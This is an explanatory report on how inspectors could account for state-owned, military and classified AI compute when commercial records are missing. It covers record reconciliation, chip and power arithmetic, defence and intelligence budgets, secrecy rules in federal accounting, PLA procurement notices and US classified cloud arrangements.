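# Accounting for state-owned and military AI compute when commercial records are missing

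## How record reconciliation works and which records a state owner removes

AI compute is the specialised chips, and the buildings and power supply behind them, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements to limit or license its largest uses, and any such agreement needs a way to check what the parties declare. Record reconciliation is one possible way. The checker compares the owner's declaration with electricity bills, cloud contracts and records of chip sales, then tries to explain any difference.

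Nuclear inspectors have long used record reconciliation, keeping accounts of uranium and plutonium and looking for quantities that have gone missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to a registry that would follow every advanced chip from fabrication to destruction. The registry is still only proposed, so for now a checker has to reconstruct a chip's history from records that people made to get paid, get planning permission or satisfy shareholders. Unlike a company, a defence ministry can often avoid making these records.

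### The procedure

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty that leans on the method. They would collect several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro, then set those against the clusters that owners report. In general form, the checker does the following:

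1. Count the AI chips the owner has acquired, using both the owner's invoices and the suppliers' sales ledgers.
2. Subtract the chips that the owner has resold or retired. Each one needs proof, since "scrapped" is an easy word to write beside a chip that still works.
3. Convert the remaining chips into computing capacity and into electricity.
4. Compare the results with the electricity bills, the cloud contracts and the work that the owner says the chips did.
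5. Examine the residual, meaning whatever quantity is left once everything traceable is gone.

Chips differ in speed, so converting them to capacity requires a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent (H100e). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, defines it as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues divide a chip's speed at the lowest numerical precision it supports, down to 8-bit arithmetic, by the H100's 8-bit speed. The unit suits training better than running finished models. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has about a seventh of the H100's raw speed, so 100,000 H20s would enter the ledger as only about 14,000 H100e. Yet Pilz and colleagues note that the H20 performs comparably to the H100 on some of the work of running models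 because its memory is fast.

For electricity, the same researchers multiply four numbers:

facility power = rated power of one chip × number of chips × server overhead × facility factor

Server overhead covers the processors, storage and network switches around the AI chips. The facility factor covers cooling and losses in power conversion.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, prefer chips to electricity as the main ledger because electricity has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would be more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They also say that developers are learning to train one model across many data centres, so a search for one giant building could miss the activity. Electricity could still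 in principle serve as the main ledger, with chips as the cross-check.

### Completeness and correctness

Completeness is whether the owner has declared all its chips, and correctness is whether the declared chips do what the owner says they do. Baker and colleagues build their framework on the same two concepts. They also count undeclared work on a declared chip as a failure of completeness, but it is simpler to treat it as a failure of correctness, since the checker already knows where the chip is.

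A verification regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely. A state that can leave a whole site off its declaration has little reason to forge the logs at the sites it declares.

Correctness depends less on who the owner is than completeness does. Scher and Thiergart describe a kind of chip-hour accounting in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the checker verifies the register, and the owner then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. This succeeds or fails in much the same way in an army data centre as in a corporate one, provided inspectors are allowed in. State ownership harms the method mainly by weakening completeness, which depends on records that outsiders hold. A state can often stop outsiders from making those records or from showing them to anyone.

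### A company that declares 100,000 H100s

Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s. Its invoices and other paperwork show that it bought 112,000, resold 7,000 and scrapped 5,000, so the chip count balances.

An H100 is rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, a figure it takes from the specifications of Nvidia's H100 server. That gives just under 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or about 128 megawatts (MW) for the computers. At Epoch AI's typical facility factor of 1.3, the whole site needs about 166 MW of electricity.

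The energy on the utility's bill works out to an average draw of 220 MW, about 54 MW of which is unexplained. That is enough to run about 33,000 more H100s, including cooling.

The excess power could come from 33,000 hidden chips, but it could also come from ordinary servers or wasteful cooling. Epoch AI puts facility power at 20 to 50 percent above the power of the computers. At 50 percent, the declared chips would account for 191 MW, which still leaves 29 MW unexplained. So the checker goes back to the supplier's ledger. If it shows 145,000 chips delivered to this customer instead of 112,000, the surplus in deliveries matches the excess power, and the innocent explanations become hard to believe.

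A bill that matches the 166 MW figure is weaker evidence than one that doesn't, because that figure assumes every chip runs at full load. According to Epoch AI, data centres typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity, so an honest company's bill should come to about 100 to 133 MW. At 80 percent load, a bill for exactly 166 MW would fit a site with 125,000 chips.

Published conversions between chip count and power draw also disagree, even when nobody is hiding anything. Pilz and colleagues used an overhead of 2.03 with a facility factor of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 156 MW for the same chips. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives 140 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use 10 MW for 10,000 H100e, which scales to 100 MW for 100,000. A checker would want to measure the conversion at one open site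 before accusing anybody. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think such energy figures may be too coarse to catch anything except large violations.

### The same chips under four kinds of state ownership or direction

If the 100,000 H100s were in a government laboratory, most of the calculation would still work. Civil laboratories tend to publish their tenders and advertise their machines. El Capitan, the largest public AI supercomputer known to Pilz and colleagues, has a publicly known performance even though it belongs to the nuclear-weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Two records are less useful, because the accounts usually cover a whole agency rather than one machine, and the electricity meter may also serve other experiments on the site. If the computers have their own meter, a 220 MW bill shows the same 54 MW gap as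 before.

A military data centre lacks many more of these records. It may be on a base where no local authority issues permits, and it may share an electricity meter with workshops, housing and radar. A checker who learns that the base draws 220 MW then can't tell how much of that power the computers should be using. If the base generates its own power, there may be no bill. A more serious problem is that there may be no declaration to start from, which makes steps four and five impossible. The 100,000 chips then show up only as a gap in the supplier's records.

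A classified cloud is commercial capacity set apart for secret government work, under contracts that are partly or wholly unpublished. The provider owns the chips, pays for the power and reports to its shareholders, so all 100,000 chips are on record and completeness is largely preserved. But if 20,000 of them serve an intelligence agency, the provider may not be free to tell the checker anything about 14.4 million of the 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which the state mainly threatens correctness.

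In a state-directed computing network, such as the one China is building, a government plans, connects or allocates the data centres of several owners as one national resource. If the 100,000 chips are spread over ten owners, at about 17 MW a site, each site's sale, bill and permit may well exist, but the sites are hard to add up. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese computing zones with several campuses sometimes publish a single total, that performance figures often omit the numerical precision, and that some sources count server racks instead of chips. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so an accurate published performance total that omits the precision could mean either 100,000 chips or 50,000.

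Practice varies between countries, but the typical pattern is this:

| Record | Company | Government laboratory | Military data centre | Classified cloud | State-directed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's sale | Survives | Survives | Survives with the supplier, perhaps under an intermediary's name | Survives | Survives site by site, unless the state also controls the supplier |
| Utility bill | Survives | Usually survives, sometimes shared with other buildings | Merged into the bill for the base, or absent | Survives, but not split by customer | Survives site by site |
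| Permit | Survives | Survives in part | Usually absent or secret | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Contract | Survives, though private | Usually public | Often secret | Secret in part or whole | Scattered across many owners |
| Audited accounts | Survive | Cover the agency, not the machine | At best a line in a larger budget | Survive, with secret work inside company totals | Separate for each owner, with no total |

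The supplier's record of the sale is the most dependable, because the seller is not the owner. Scher and colleagues rely heavily on this, arguing that even classified programmes will "likely have sourced their chips through traceable channels" at some point. Their argument is persuasive where the supplier is independent of the buyer's government and opens its books, but much less so where supplier and buyer answer to the same state. Huawei is on their list of suppliers, and an American inspector would see its sales records only with Beijing's permission. A Chinese inspector asking Nvidia about deliveries to the Pentagon would face the same problem in reverse. Scher and colleagues also suggest that international inspectors could spot-check samples of sales data instead of reading complete records. Spot checks are good at testing whether a listed sale is genuine but poor at finding unlisted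 sales, which a complete count would have to include.

Researchers differ on how much record reconciliation a checker could do without the other state's consent. Wasil and colleagues class customs data, financial intelligence and energy monitoring as methods a country can use unilaterally, though they expect it to get grid data through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten list power monitoring as needing the utility's cooperation. Getting an ordinary electricity bill surely does need it, and the government that owns the data centre may also own or regulate the utility.

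Koopmanschap and Barten also did the subtraction for the whole world, using Epoch AI's ownership estimates. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million trace to a known company. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is ten times the size of the example company, so the bound is only somewhat reassuring. Chips with a known owner may also still have no known location. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which starts from company announcements, news reports and third-party databases, had located only 15 percent of the 20.2 million.

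Most of that residual probably has an innocent explanation, but the estimation method makes this hard to confirm. Epoch AI assigns Nvidia's chips to the largest buyers using Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Ministries and armies don't publish figures like these, so their chips will tend to end up in the residual whether or not anyone is hiding them.

### How much computing governments own

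How much the missing records matter depends on how much AI compute governments own. The best-known figures come from Pilz and colleagues' dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, defined as single-campus systems with at least 1 percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. Public owners held about 60 percent of the total performance in 2019 and about 15 percent by March 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent, and owners of mixed type held the rest. El Capitan had 22 percent of the performance of xAI's Colossus, the largest corporate system.

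"Public" here includes universities, so governments alone hold an even smaller share. But the researchers class a system as private if a company owns it, which, as worded, would include a system owned by a state-owned telecoms firm. Government agencies can also rent machines from companies. Ownership has probably become more concentrated since then. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

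The dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimated this by comparing it with estimates of chip production (about 10 percent coverage), the reported chip stocks of eight large companies (about 15 percent) and a market-research estimate of China's total capacity (10 to 20 percent). Many companies don't disclose their systems or announce only the largest, and Chinese owners have reason to avoid the attention of American regulators.

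The researchers suspect that their dataset covers governments better than companies, since governments are usually more open about their projects, and that the true public share is therefore below 15 percent. This seems right for national laboratories, but it can't be right for unannounced military sites, because the search began from announcements, press reports and voluntary rankings. The systems in the dataset total a little over a million H100e, so discovering one military data centre with 100,000 H100s would raise the public share from about 15 percent to above 20.

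## What government budgets and audited accounts reveal about computing

A military data centre with 100,000 H100s would cost several billion dollars. Most governments publish at least their total defence spending, so a checker who can't get the invoices could start from that figure and estimate how many chips the government might have bought.

That calculation needs a price per chip. According to Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a dollar spent on H100s in mid-2025 bought about 22 billion operations per second at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs roughly a thousand trillion operations per second, which implies a price of about $45,000. Berg and Ho treat hardware as 80 percent of the full cost, which is therefore about $56,000 a chip. The 100,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion for the hardware alone, or $5.6 billion in all. Berg and Ho also assume that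 a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, which would put an H100e at about $35,000 by mid-2026. Using the $45,000 price therefore probably understates how many chips a given sum can buy now.

### The American intelligence totals

The United States publishes two totals for intelligence spending, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains what they cover. The National Intelligence Program pays for all of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), plus the strategic work of agencies such as the National Security Agency. The Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports military operations. The law requires the government to publish the national total. The Pentagon voluntarily publishes the military total, with figures going back to 2007.

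Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) ("Department of War" is a newer second name for the Pentagon). The government publishes very little else about these budgets. It doesn't have to disclose how much each agency or programme received, and neither announcement mentions computing.

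Both totals also leave out a lot of government computing, including machines that the armed forces use for logistics, weapons design or anything else that isn't intelligence. The United States pays for its nuclear weapons through the Department of Energy, as the think tank CSIS notes in *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, so a supercomputer like El Capitan is probably not in the Pentagon's budget. The Congressional Research Service says that money from the military programme may also expand national systems, so one data centre's cost can be spread over both intelligence programmes.

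More detailed figures exist in classified budget books that go to the congressional intelligence committees. A foreign verifier would need the US government's consent to read them.

### What the accounting rules let agencies change

Federal agencies also publish annual financial statements, which ought to be the nearest thing to a company's audited accounts. In 2016 the Pentagon, then preparing for its first full audits, warned that the ordinary accounting rules would force it to reveal secrets. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB), which writes those rules, responded two years later with *Statement of Federal Financial Accounting Standards 56* (2018). It lets agencies alter their public statements in three ways to protect classified information:

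- An agency can present an amount under a different line without explaining the move, and can omit disclosures that it would normally owe, provided that its net results and net position stay the same.
- An organisation can drop out of one agency's accounts and go into another's, even if that changes the bottom line of both.
- FASAB can issue interpretations, which may themselves be classified, that permit further changes. These too can affect the bottom line.

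Every agency must print the same notice that the standards allow certain changes to financial statements, and no agency may disclose whether it has made any. The Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board (FASAB) reasoned that if only agencies with altered statements printed the notice, readers could identify them and see when an agency started or stopped making changes.

This makes the public statements a poor basis for reconciliation. If an agency's equipment line looks too small to include a $4.5 billion cluster, the agency may not own one, or it may have recorded the cost elsewhere. Adding up the whole government's accounts should cancel out transfers between agencies, but the total wouldn't show what the money bought.

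An agency might not need Statement 56 to keep such a cluster out of view, because accounting standards don't apply to items too small to affect a reasonable reader's judgment. The Pentagon had about $4.6 trillion in assets in fiscal 2025, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Independent Auditor’s Reports on the DoD FY 2025 Financial Statements* (2025). A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be worth about 0.1 percent of that. It would stand out more in the accounts of a single small agency.

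The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Accounting Board Okays Deceptive Budget Practices* that some government overseers and accountants opposed the new standard. According to the same article, agencies must keep accurate accounts separately for auditors to examine in a classified setting. FASAB defends the standard by arguing that agencies might otherwise have had to classify their entire statements. That is a fair answer to American taxpayers, who at least know that someone with a clearance can see the real figures, but it does little for a foreign inspector unless the United States agrees to let those auditors confirm some of what they have seen.

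The real figures are also poorly kept. In November 2026 the Pentagon failed its audit for the ninth year in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The department has about 149 financial management systems, parts of which run on 50-year-old code. The year before, the inspector general issued a disclaimer of opinion, meaning the auditors couldn't get enough evidence to judge the accounts.

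The Pentagon's chief financial officer said that 14 of its 25 reporting entities had passed their audits, up from 11, and that they held 56 percent of its assets. But according to the department's account, which Newsroom America summarised in *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026), that percentage includes opinions that the auditors don't expect to issue until January and February 2027. Two of those opinions are on the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and both reports will be classified.

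A failed audit means that the auditors can't vouch for the records, not that anything is missing. A pass wouldn't help much in verifying compute either, because under FASAB's rules a statement altered to protect secrets still complies with accepted accounting principles. An agency could therefore move a supercomputer to another line and still get a clean opinion.

### China's official budget and the outside estimates

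Outside estimates of China's military spending are higher than its official defence budget, and they differ from one another. The official budget was 1.78 trillion yuan in 2025 and 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion) in 2026. CSIS puts the 2025 budget at about $246.5 billion and compares it with independent estimates for the same year of $335.5 billion from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). The Pentagon said in 2025 that China's real spending might be 32 to 63 percent above the official figure, which would be $325 billion to $402 billion when applied to the 2025 budget.

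Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) give the highest serious estimate, about $471 billion for 2024, in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*. They wrote the paper partly to rebut claims of nearly $700 billion.

These differences have two causes. One is which items analysts add to the official budget. CSIS lists spending that the budget leaves out: some military research and development, parts of the space programme, mobilisation funds, the running costs of provincial bases, and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force with a central budget of $25.1 billion in 2025. SIPRI starts from the official budget and adds similar items. The method it had used since 1999 also added arms imports, as Tian and Su (2021) explain in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*. Research and development matters most here because a military AI cluster could easily be counted under it.

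The other is how the analyst converts yuan into dollars. Fravel and his co-authors also add off-budget spending, but much of their higher figure comes from purchasing power parity, which values money by what it buys at home. A Chinese soldier costs less than an American one, so the same budget pays for more soldiers. CSIS says this raises their estimate to about 1.4 times its level at market exchange rates, which implies a market-rate figure of about $336 billion, very close to SIPRI's. The adjustment makes sense for soldiers' pay but not for imported chips, because a buyer in Beijing pays the world price, or more if smugglers are involved. A checker who treated the extra $135 billion as money for chips would count three million H100e that result only from the conversion rate.

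Even the more modest disagreements are large next to a cluster:

| Difference, all for 2025 | Billion dollars | H100e at $45,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Two dollar values that CSIS gives for the same official budget | 1.7 | 38,000 |
| SIPRI's estimate and IISS's estimate | 5.5 | 122,000 |
| Low and high ends of the Pentagon's range | 76 | 1.7 million |
| Official budget and SIPRI's estimate | 89 | 2.0 million |

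The difference in the top row is probably due only to the use of two exchange rates. The second row is more informative because SIPRI and IISS nearly agree, yet the gap between their figures is still large enough to cover the cost of the example company's entire stock of 100,000 H100s.

The table shows only how much compute a checker could miss by relying on budgets alone. Its numbers are not estimates of how many chips China's military has. Most of the $89 billion surely goes on things like police wages and rocket research, and China would struggle to obtain two million H100e at any price.

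Beijing splits its official budget into just three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. CSIS found that the United Nations has this split for only some years. Equipment took 42.4 percent in 2024, up from about a third in the mid-2000s. A change of one percentage point in that share would be worth about 55,000 H100e, and a checker could not tell whether the money went to computers or ships.

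### The CIA's 1976 revision of Soviet military spending

American analysts faced a similar problem in the Cold War, and for years they got the answer badly wrong. The Soviet Union published a defence budget that nobody in Washington believed, so the CIA built its own. Its analysts counted Soviet missiles, ships, aircraft and troops, estimated what each cost in rubles, and added up the results:

spending = sum of (number of each item × estimated price of that item)

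The method needed no Soviet cooperation. The CIA used it in *Soviet Defense Spending* to estimate that military and space spending was about 28 billion rubles in 1974. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its estimates. Its *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) gave 40 to 45 billion rubles for 1970 and 52 to 57 billion for 1976, which implies about 48 to 53 billion for 1974. The comparison is rough because the two reports define spending slightly differently.

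The estimated burden of defence spending on the Soviet economy changed just as much. Before the revision, the CIA put it at about 6 percent of gross national product in the mid-1970s, according to *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets*, a press article from the time. Afterwards, the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put it at 11 to 13 percent from 1967 to 1977, depending on what counted as defence.

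Most of the increase came from revised prices rather than newly discovered weapons. The analysts had assumed that Soviet factories made weapons far more cheaply than they did. Errors in counting individual weapons might partly cancel out, but an error about the general level of prices skews the estimate for every item in the same direction. According to the press article, the agency had already conceded that the true burden would be higher if several of its estimates were all too low.

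A checker who starts from a budget has to reverse the CIA's formula and divide money by price to estimate the number of chips. The CIA had independent counts to fall back on when its prices were wrong, but a checker with only budgets does not, so any error in the price carries directly into the chip estimate. The $89 billion gap in the Chinese figures could buy 2.0 million chips at $45,000 per H100e, or 2.5 million at $35,000. The Soviet case is a good reason to count the chips first where that is possible.

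### Budgets as a limit on the largest programmes

Budgets are still worth examining, mainly because some programmes are too big to hide in them. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project, at its peak, took 0.4 percent of American GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and that the Apollo programme took 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. The Manhattan Project figure is more than the latest appropriations for the two American intelligence programmes combined, and about half of China's official defence budget. Neither the American nor the Chinese government could easily pay for a secret AI project on that scale without changing some published total.

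Budgets set only a loose limit on anything smaller. If the Pentagon had spent its entire 2026 military intelligence budget of $30.9 billion on chips, it could have bought about 690,000 H100e at $45,000 each, or about 880,000 at $35,000. Even the lower figure is nearly seven times the 100,000-chip cluster that a checker might be looking for.

The limit also applies only if the state buys its own chips. The national project that Berg and Ho imagine would reach 27 million H100e largely by pooling computing that private companies had already paid for or would have bought anyway. Computing taken over in this way might barely appear in the defence budget, and the same applies to a state-directed computing network owned by companies or local authorities.

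Budgets can also show a change of direction, even when the level is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for $33.6 billion for military intelligence in fiscal 2026 and $50.0 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*. The $16.4 billion increase would buy about 360,000 H100e, but the announcement refers only to the secretary's strategic priorities, so the money could be for satellites or drones as easily as for computers. The request for the national intelligence programme was $81.9 billion in both years. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) confirms the second figure. The total would be the same even if the agencies had moved several billion dollars from satellites to chips.

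The Soviet record gives some reason to distrust estimated trends as well. Before 1976, the CIA's figures showed the military burden falling by half between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s, but the revised figures showed it nearly flat. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that by 1986 the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought the burden had risen, from 12 to 14 percent in the early 1970s to 15 to 17 percent in the early 1980s. They had also moved the start of a slowdown in Soviet military spending from 1976 back to 1974, so they were still correcting the date about a decade after the slowdown began. AI compute can grow much faster than analysts made those corrections. Berg and Ho note that xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months.

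## Military tender notices and classified cloud contracts

Military contracts usually show what was bought, which budget totals rarely do. Armies publish a surprising number of them, because suppliers can't bid for work they haven't heard of. Several groups of researchers have read thousands of Chinese tender notices to find out which AI chips the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys.

### The 97 chips of 2020

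The best-known study is *Silicon Twist*, published in 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 24 contracts for AI chips, covering 97 chips.

The 66,000 records were narrowed to 24 mainly by keyword search. According to Fifotech's summary, terms such as "GPU" and "microprocessor" reduced the field to 323 contracts, of which 24 explicitly mentioned advanced products. These were GPUs (the type of chip that includes the H100), chips that a buyer can reconfigure, and chips built for one kind of task. Only 11 of the 24 contracts gave a quantity, so the total of 97 is probably a minimum even for that small group.

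Nearly all the chips were American designs, from Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel or Microsemi. CSET found no public record of the PLA or the defence companies ordering high-end AI chips from a Chinese designer such as Huawei's HiSilicon.

Ninety-seven chips is about a thousandth of the 100,000-chip example cluster, and it can't be close to the PLA's real total for 2020. The sample leaves out secret purchases and many indirect ones. Fifotech reports that the PLA awarded close to 2,000 classified contracts between March and December 2020, any of which could have included AI chips. CSET says that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which buy American chips themselves. A contract for an image-recognition system doesn't have to name the system's processors.

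Secrecy could also have affected the finding about American designs. If the PLA kept its Chinese-made chips mainly for classified projects, a public sample would contain few of them.

### Larger samples from 2025 and 2026

CSET researchers later analyzed more documents in two reports. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) uses notices of contracts that the PLA had already awarded. *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses the PLA's requests for proposals, which come earlier in the procurement process.

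Other organisations have done similar work. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese firms, published *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers universities and research institutes, some with military ties. For *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), Cheung and Lau searched a PLA procurement portal for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company.

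| Study | Documents | Period | Chips or money found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 66,000 purchase records | 2020 | 97 AI chips in 24 contracts |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI-related award notices | 2023–2024 | $535.5 million, across the 2,090 notices that gave a value |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–2024 | No total; mostly sets chip requests aside |
| WireScreen | More than 3,800 procurement records | 2019–2025 | More than 540 records naming a chip model |
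| C4ADS | Procurement contracts | July 2025–January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million |
| Cheung and Lau | Notices on the PLA portal | Six months of 2025 | Dozens of documents asking for DeepSeek-based tools |

The rows can't simply be added up, because the periods overlap and the same purchase may be in several datasets. They are also samples drawn from a very large pool. Cheung and Lau say the portal posts around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would post as many notices as CSET's entire 2020 sample contains in under three days, so either the PLA now publishes far more or the two figures count different things.

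The sums are small. The award notices with a stated value average about $256,000 and total $535.5 million. At $45,000 per H100, that total would buy about 11,900 chips, and much of it surely went on other things, since McFaul and colleagues also counted autonomous vehicles and virtual-reality systems as AI-related. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost more than eight times the total.

So either the PLA hadn't bought a cluster of that size by the end of 2024 or it bought one another way. McFaul and colleagues note that a firm that does well in public tenders can gain access to non-public, invitation-only or sole-source contracts. A military would presumably use those for its larger and more sensitive purchases.

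### From a request to a delivered chip

A request for chips shows only that somebody wanted them. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say the documents don't allow them to judge the scale of its use.

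Some tenders fail. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to the PLA's Cyberspace Force, had to relist some tenders for American technology in another form, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Counting both versions would record two purchases where there may have been none. C4ADS's examples also include a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten gaming cards.

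An award notice is better evidence than a tender notice because a supplier has agreed to deliver, but it doesn't show that the chips arrived. The New York Times points out this limit in WireScreen's records. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, told the paper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more and that the requests fell far short of that.

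Both men claim more than the records support. It would be very surprising if none of the chips in several hundred records had arrived, but irrefutable proof would require something like a delivery receipt. Small public orders don't show that the total is small, since a military has the most reason to keep its largest orders secret.

Estimating computing capacity from a contract also introduces error. The largest contract that WireScreen documents is for a cluster of 474 nodes, or servers, which the National University of Defense Technology bought for about $55 million. That is about $116,000 a node. Nodes commonly hold eight H100s, which alone would cost $360,000, so many of these nodes probably hold fewer chips, cheaper ones, or none. Assuming eight H100s in every node gives 3,792 H100s, while dividing the full price by $45,000 per H100 gives only about 1,200 H100e. The two estimates differ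 by a factor of three even though both the price and the node count are published.

Keyword searches miss some chips. WireScreen found that military units often sought Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase looked domestic. C4ADS found restricted chips inside large orders that covered many products and vendors. In a later publication, C4ADS (2026) says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, partly because it counts only chips named in the available documents and trade data.

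The 2020 finding about American designs is also out of date. One of the largest PLA contracts that Cheung and Lau describe went to 100 Trust, a private company whose computing hardware mainly uses Huawei processors and AI chips. The company has sold AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan to the PLA and other defence customers. A study that searches mainly for Nvidia model names will miss a growing share of the PLA's purchases as the PLA moves to Chinese suppliers.

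### Limits on access to the notices

A foreign checker can read Chinese tenders without Beijing's cooperation, but only while Beijing keeps them public. In March 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China told data providers to restrict overseas access to information including procurement documents, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Bloomberg's summary of the same report adds that studies by American think tanks had alarmed senior officials, and that *Silicon Twist* in particular had drawn their attention. The Journal's sources were people who had consulted with the authorities, so this account of the motive is second-hand.

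Research continued after the order, and all the later studies use at least some documents from after March 2023. But Probasco and colleagues say their 9,000 requests are "no longer accessible online", without giving a reason. McFaul and colleagues are missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023, though this gap may be unrelated to the order. Many Chinese government websites fail to load from abroad because of poor network connections, so a missing page isn't proof of censorship.

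Whoever saved the notices in time may now hold the only copies that outsiders can consult. Probasco and colleagues also leave out references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. A government accused on this evidence could deny that a document was genuine, and a third party would struggle to establish whether it was. Reuters had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when it said it couldn't verify all of the several hundred tenders Cheung had analysed, although its own search found PLA affiliates seeking Huawei chips (Taipei Times, 2025).

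### American classified computing in 2026

In the United States, three recent arrangements put private companies between the government and its chips. That changes who holds the records.

CoreWeave rents AI chips to the largest AI developers. In July 2026, it and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's cloud inside secure facilities for American intelligence and defence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). Leidos will handle the security accreditation and adapt the system to the agencies' work.

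CoreWeave would hold the invoices for any chips it buys, while the agencies and their contractors would hold the agreements for using them. An outsider can see the announcement and the two companies' published accounts, but probably not those agreements. CoreWeave's total revenue should include its earnings from the work, even if the accounts don't list them separately. An outsider couldn't be certain of this, because American securities law lets the head of an agency exempt a company in writing from some bookkeeping duties on national-security grounds.

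Who owns the chips determines where they appear in company records. If CoreWeave owns them, they stay in its asset total. If an agency buys the hardware and pays CoreWeave to run it, CoreWeave records the service fee as revenue but does not list the chips as assets, so the checker would have to look for them in the server maker's sales.

*AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (Konkel, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business launched a Secret Cloud for industry's classified work in June 2026. A customer would typically be a company with a secret government contract. Amazon and that company would each hold a record of the sale, but a deal between two private firms needn't appear in any government list of contracts. Amazon's revenue would include the sale, but the total runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the sale would not be visible in it.

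Konkel also reports that Amazon announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for American intelligence agencies. Credits work like vouchers, so the computing they cover may bring in little or no revenue. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, $1 billion would pay for about 333 million chip-hours, or about 38,000 chips running continuously for a year. Actual use is likely to be much lower, since $1 billion is a ceiling and agencies may spend credits on storage or ordinary servers. Amazon and the agencies would know how much computing the credits had paid for, but outsiders would see only the announcement. The chips would still appear in the records of Amazon's suppliers.

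In the third arrangement, the Army leases its land to developers of commercial data centres. In November 2026 it offered long leases at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the Army's public solicitation, which rules out proposals for data centres without their own power generation, so there may be no electricity bill to check. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that the Army had already received 200 proposals after an earlier call for ideas from industry.

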